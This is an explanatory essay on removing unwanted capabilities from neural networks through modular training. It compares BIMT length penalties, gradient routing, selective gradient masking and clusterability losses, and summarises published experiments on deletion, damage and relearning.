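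Deleting almost any large group of neurons does some harm, so the test also needs a control. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) includes two good controls. Its main experiment removes the most connected 7.5% of excitatory neurons from a simulated network. One control removes the same number of excitatory neurons at random, and the other matches the number of connections lost. Removing the most connected neurons did more damage than either control, so the number of neurons or connections removed can't explain the result.

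Random deletion is too easy a control for BIMT, because most neurons in a trained network are unused. Suppose only nine of the 100 neurons in a layer affect the output, and a module contains three of the nine. Three neurons chosen at random will miss all nine about 75% of the time, so deleting them will do no harm. A fairer control deletes other neurons with the same total weight, or a set that raises the overall loss by the same amount. The module passes the test if deleting it harms mainly the target ability and the control deletion does not.

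### Cuts in networks with a known structure

The formula and addition networks are simple enough that we can work out what a cut would do. The table assumes that each network computes its task as the connectivity graph suggests.

| Network | Part deleted | Harmed | Unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (a), independence | module for x₁ and x₃ | y₂ | y₁ |
| Formula (b), feature sharing | neuron for x₃² | y₃ | y₁, y₂ |
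| Formula (b) | neuron for x₂² | y₂, y₃ | y₁ |
| Formula (b) | neuron for x₁² | all three outputs | none |
| Modular addition | any one root | accuracy on the whole task | none |

In formula (a), a separate module computes y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. Removing that module makes the second output a constant, so its mean squared error is at least about 2.29. The first output changes only through any faint connections between the modules. Restoring y₂ should take about as much training as teaching it to a new small network, because the surviving module works on different inputs.

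This works because the unwanted ability corresponds to a whole output. If the developer wanted to remove only sin(πx₄), deleting its module would also remove x₂², because the module computes their sum, y₁. The developer would instead have to cut one branch inside the module, which takes closer analysis than finding the module.

Formula (b) is harder. Suppose the developer wants to remove the first output, x₁², and keep x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Deleting the neuron for x₁² ruins all three. Cutting only the connection from that neuron to the first output leaves the others intact. But if the output is proportional to the neuron's activity, one training example with x₁ ≠ 0 is enough to work out the missing weight. A user can also get x₁² without retraining the network, by setting x₂ to 0 and reading the second output. The network needs x₁² to compute the outputs the developer wants to keep,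 so no cut can satisfy all the conditions.

Every root in the addition network contributes to all the answers, so the developer might instead try to remove a single answer, such as 7, by deleting its output neuron. But in the trigonometric algorithm, the output weights for the 59 answers are evenly spaced points on circles. Anyone who plotted the other 58 would see the gap and could restore the missing weights without any training.

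### The closest test with a length penalty

A limited search found no study that checked all the conditions for removal in a network trained with a length penalty, though one may exist. Soligo and colleagues came closest, with agents trained to navigate. They disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional world, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a strongly penalised network for the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the worlds with moving obstacles, the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions.

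With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. In one such network for the key task, disabling the first module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the second reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

Filling a module with large negative numbers is also different from deleting it. The negative numbers probably lower the scores for certain actions so much that the agent avoids them. In some of these networks, training had disconnected an action from every input, yet the agent could still choose it whenever the other actions scored lower. An agent with a deleted module might therefore keep moving along the axis, regardless of where anything is. The interventions also don't test whether the network could relearn the capability.

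### Why the penalty may draw the wrong boundary

A length penalty brings neurons that exchange signals closer together. Whether an ability is unwanted depends on what people might do with it, which the penalty doesn't measure.

In the grid worlds, agents trained with a length penalty developed one module per axis of movement. A developer who wanted an agent to go to diamonds but never to ghosts couldn't achieve this by deleting one of these modules. Going to a diamond or a ghost takes movement along both axes, so deleting either module would severely impair both behaviours, however cleanly the modules separate.

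In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on this problem and chose the boundary themselves. Their network had two subnetworks, one for each kind of square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square whose type the trainers could see, only the matching subnetwork learned from the episode. After training, they ran the agent with only the diamond subnetwork. When the trainers could see the type of 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much labelling.

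Shared knowledge remains a problem even when the boundary is chosen. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. They concede that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that their method may make the trade-off less severe.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. For a neuron with activity h, the method replaces h during training with

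$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(h)$$

where stop(h) has the same value as h but counts as a constant when the computer calculates gradients. The two terms always add up to h, so the network's output stays the same. The gradient that flows back through the neuron, however, shrinks by the factor m. With m = 1 the neuron learns as usual, and with m = 0 the example can't change the neuron's incoming weights through that path. The user sets m separately for each kind of example.

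For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned this into a procedure with three steps, called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the wanted texts to repair the damage.

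They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted texts were the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. To test relearning, they retrained each finished model on 64 of these stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

When every unwanted story had a label, the simplest method, training a model only on the other stories, resisted relearning best. RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representation of unwanted texts, produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of the effect. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing was about as robust as RMU.

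With incomplete labels, gradient routing beat every alternative, including leaving out the labelled stories, though it hurt performance on the wanted stories more. Cloud and colleagues attribute its advantage to what they call absorption, in which the extra neurons learn features from the labelled stories that also help with the unlabelled ones. Because these neurons already reduce the errors on the unlabelled stories, training does less to make the rest of the network learn the same features.

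A larger experiment shows how much a cut can damage the rest of a model. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a network with 700 million parameters. The table gives the rise in loss compared with the uncut model.

| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
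| General text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone harmed the model's predictions on general text more than on virology. The selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of training on general text and up to 20 steps on two virology documents, and it was modest. The rise of 0.18 in virology loss means that the model gives the correct next word (or part of a word) about 17% less probability on average, compared with 3% less for general text. Deleting 80 other neurons in each of the same layers and repairing the model in the same way would show how much of this gap comes from the routing.

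### Selective gradient masking

In gradient routing, setting the mask m to 0 protects a neuron's incoming weights from unwanted examples, but those examples can still change its outgoing weights. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the neuron's activity times the gradient at the next neuron, and the mask affects neither.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, close this leak by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. They reserve a small part of each transformer block for the unwanted knowledge and treat the training data in three ways:

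- Examples labelled as unwanted update only the reserved weights.
- Some examples labelled as wanted run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other examples train the whole model normally.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The second rule prepares the model for this removal, whereas BIMT includes no such preparation.

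Their most realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 perceptron neurons in each block for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science (strict filtering). At any given loss on general topics, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. However, it learned more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computation.

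They then trained each model on a mixture that was half biology until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning took about two thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained (about 137 million, or 3.7% of 3.7 billion). By this measure, the masked model had about as little knowledge of biology as models trained without the biology articles. Relearning may have been slower partly because the masked model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model stopped early at the same general loss, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

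Masking could also work when some labels were missing. The researchers trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the cut, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

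These models are still small, and Shilov and colleagues measured loss, not whether the models could do anything dangerous. They also expect that users could get around the method, as they can with filtering, by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

### Clusters without assigned contents

A third approach fixes the boundaries between modules in advance but lets training decide what goes into them. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divide the neurons in a layer into equal blocks and add a "clusterability loss" that discourages connections between blocks. Their clusterability score is 1 when the blocks don't interact at all.

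Researchers tested the blocks by switching them on and off. In a classifier of handwritten digits, individual blocks learned nearly complete circuits for some of the digits. In classifiers of small colour photographs, the circuit for a class had on average 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in the modular one. A developer could remove classes by deleting a block they depend on, but couldn't decide beforehand which classes those would be. If an unwanted class shared a block with a wanted one, deleting the block would remove both.

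Golechha and colleagues kept one module at a time in a language model with four modules and recorded which samples the model then got wrong. About 30% of samples failed whichever module was kept in an ordinary model, compared with only about 1% in the modular model. This makes the modular model easier to interpret, since one module is usually enough to explain an answer. But the modular model also had more samples that failed with just one of the four modules, which means that each of the other three could handle them alone. This redundancy makes a capability harder to remove, because deleting any one module leaves it in place.

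### Could length weighting be combined with routing?

Cloud and colleagues set a partial precedent for combining the two by using routing with an L1 penalty. They trained a network to compress images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They applied the L1 penalty to the code, not the weights, and it encouraged the halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. This decoder reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every example of 0 to 4. The test is demanding because a network trained on only one set of digits can normally encode the other set well enough to reconstruct it.

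With BIMT, one could reserve neurons at one end of each layer for the unwanted examples and use routing to direct learning from those examples into them. The length penalty would then discourage connections between the reserved neurons and those at the far end, so the rest of the network might depend less on the reserved region and lose less performance when it is deleted. The masks would have to move with the neurons when they swap, or swaps would have to stay within each region, as swaps in a transformer stay within an attention head. Otherwise, a reserved neuron could change places with an ordinary one, and the final cut would delete a neuron that had learned from all the examples.

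Too much separation, however, could prevent absorption, which requires the reserved neurons to take part in predictions on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, a design with separate subnetworks for wanted and unwanted texts, only one of which is active at a time. Unless every unwanted story had a label, deleting the subnetwork for unwanted texts did not remove the ability, because the unlabelled stories had trained the other subnetwork. A steep length penalty could have a similar effect if it removes the long connections that would bring the reserved neurons the signals they need. The ability would then develop elsewhere, and cutting out the reserved neurons would not remove it.

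Length weighting might also add little, because running some examples without the reserved weights already teaches the network not to depend on them. One could test this by training two groups of networks with selective masking, one with a plain L1 penalty and the other with a length-weighted one, matched for sparsity, and leaving some of the unwanted examples unlabelled. The length-weighted penalty would be worth using if its networks lost less general ability when the reserved weights were removed and took at least as long to relearn the unwanted capability.
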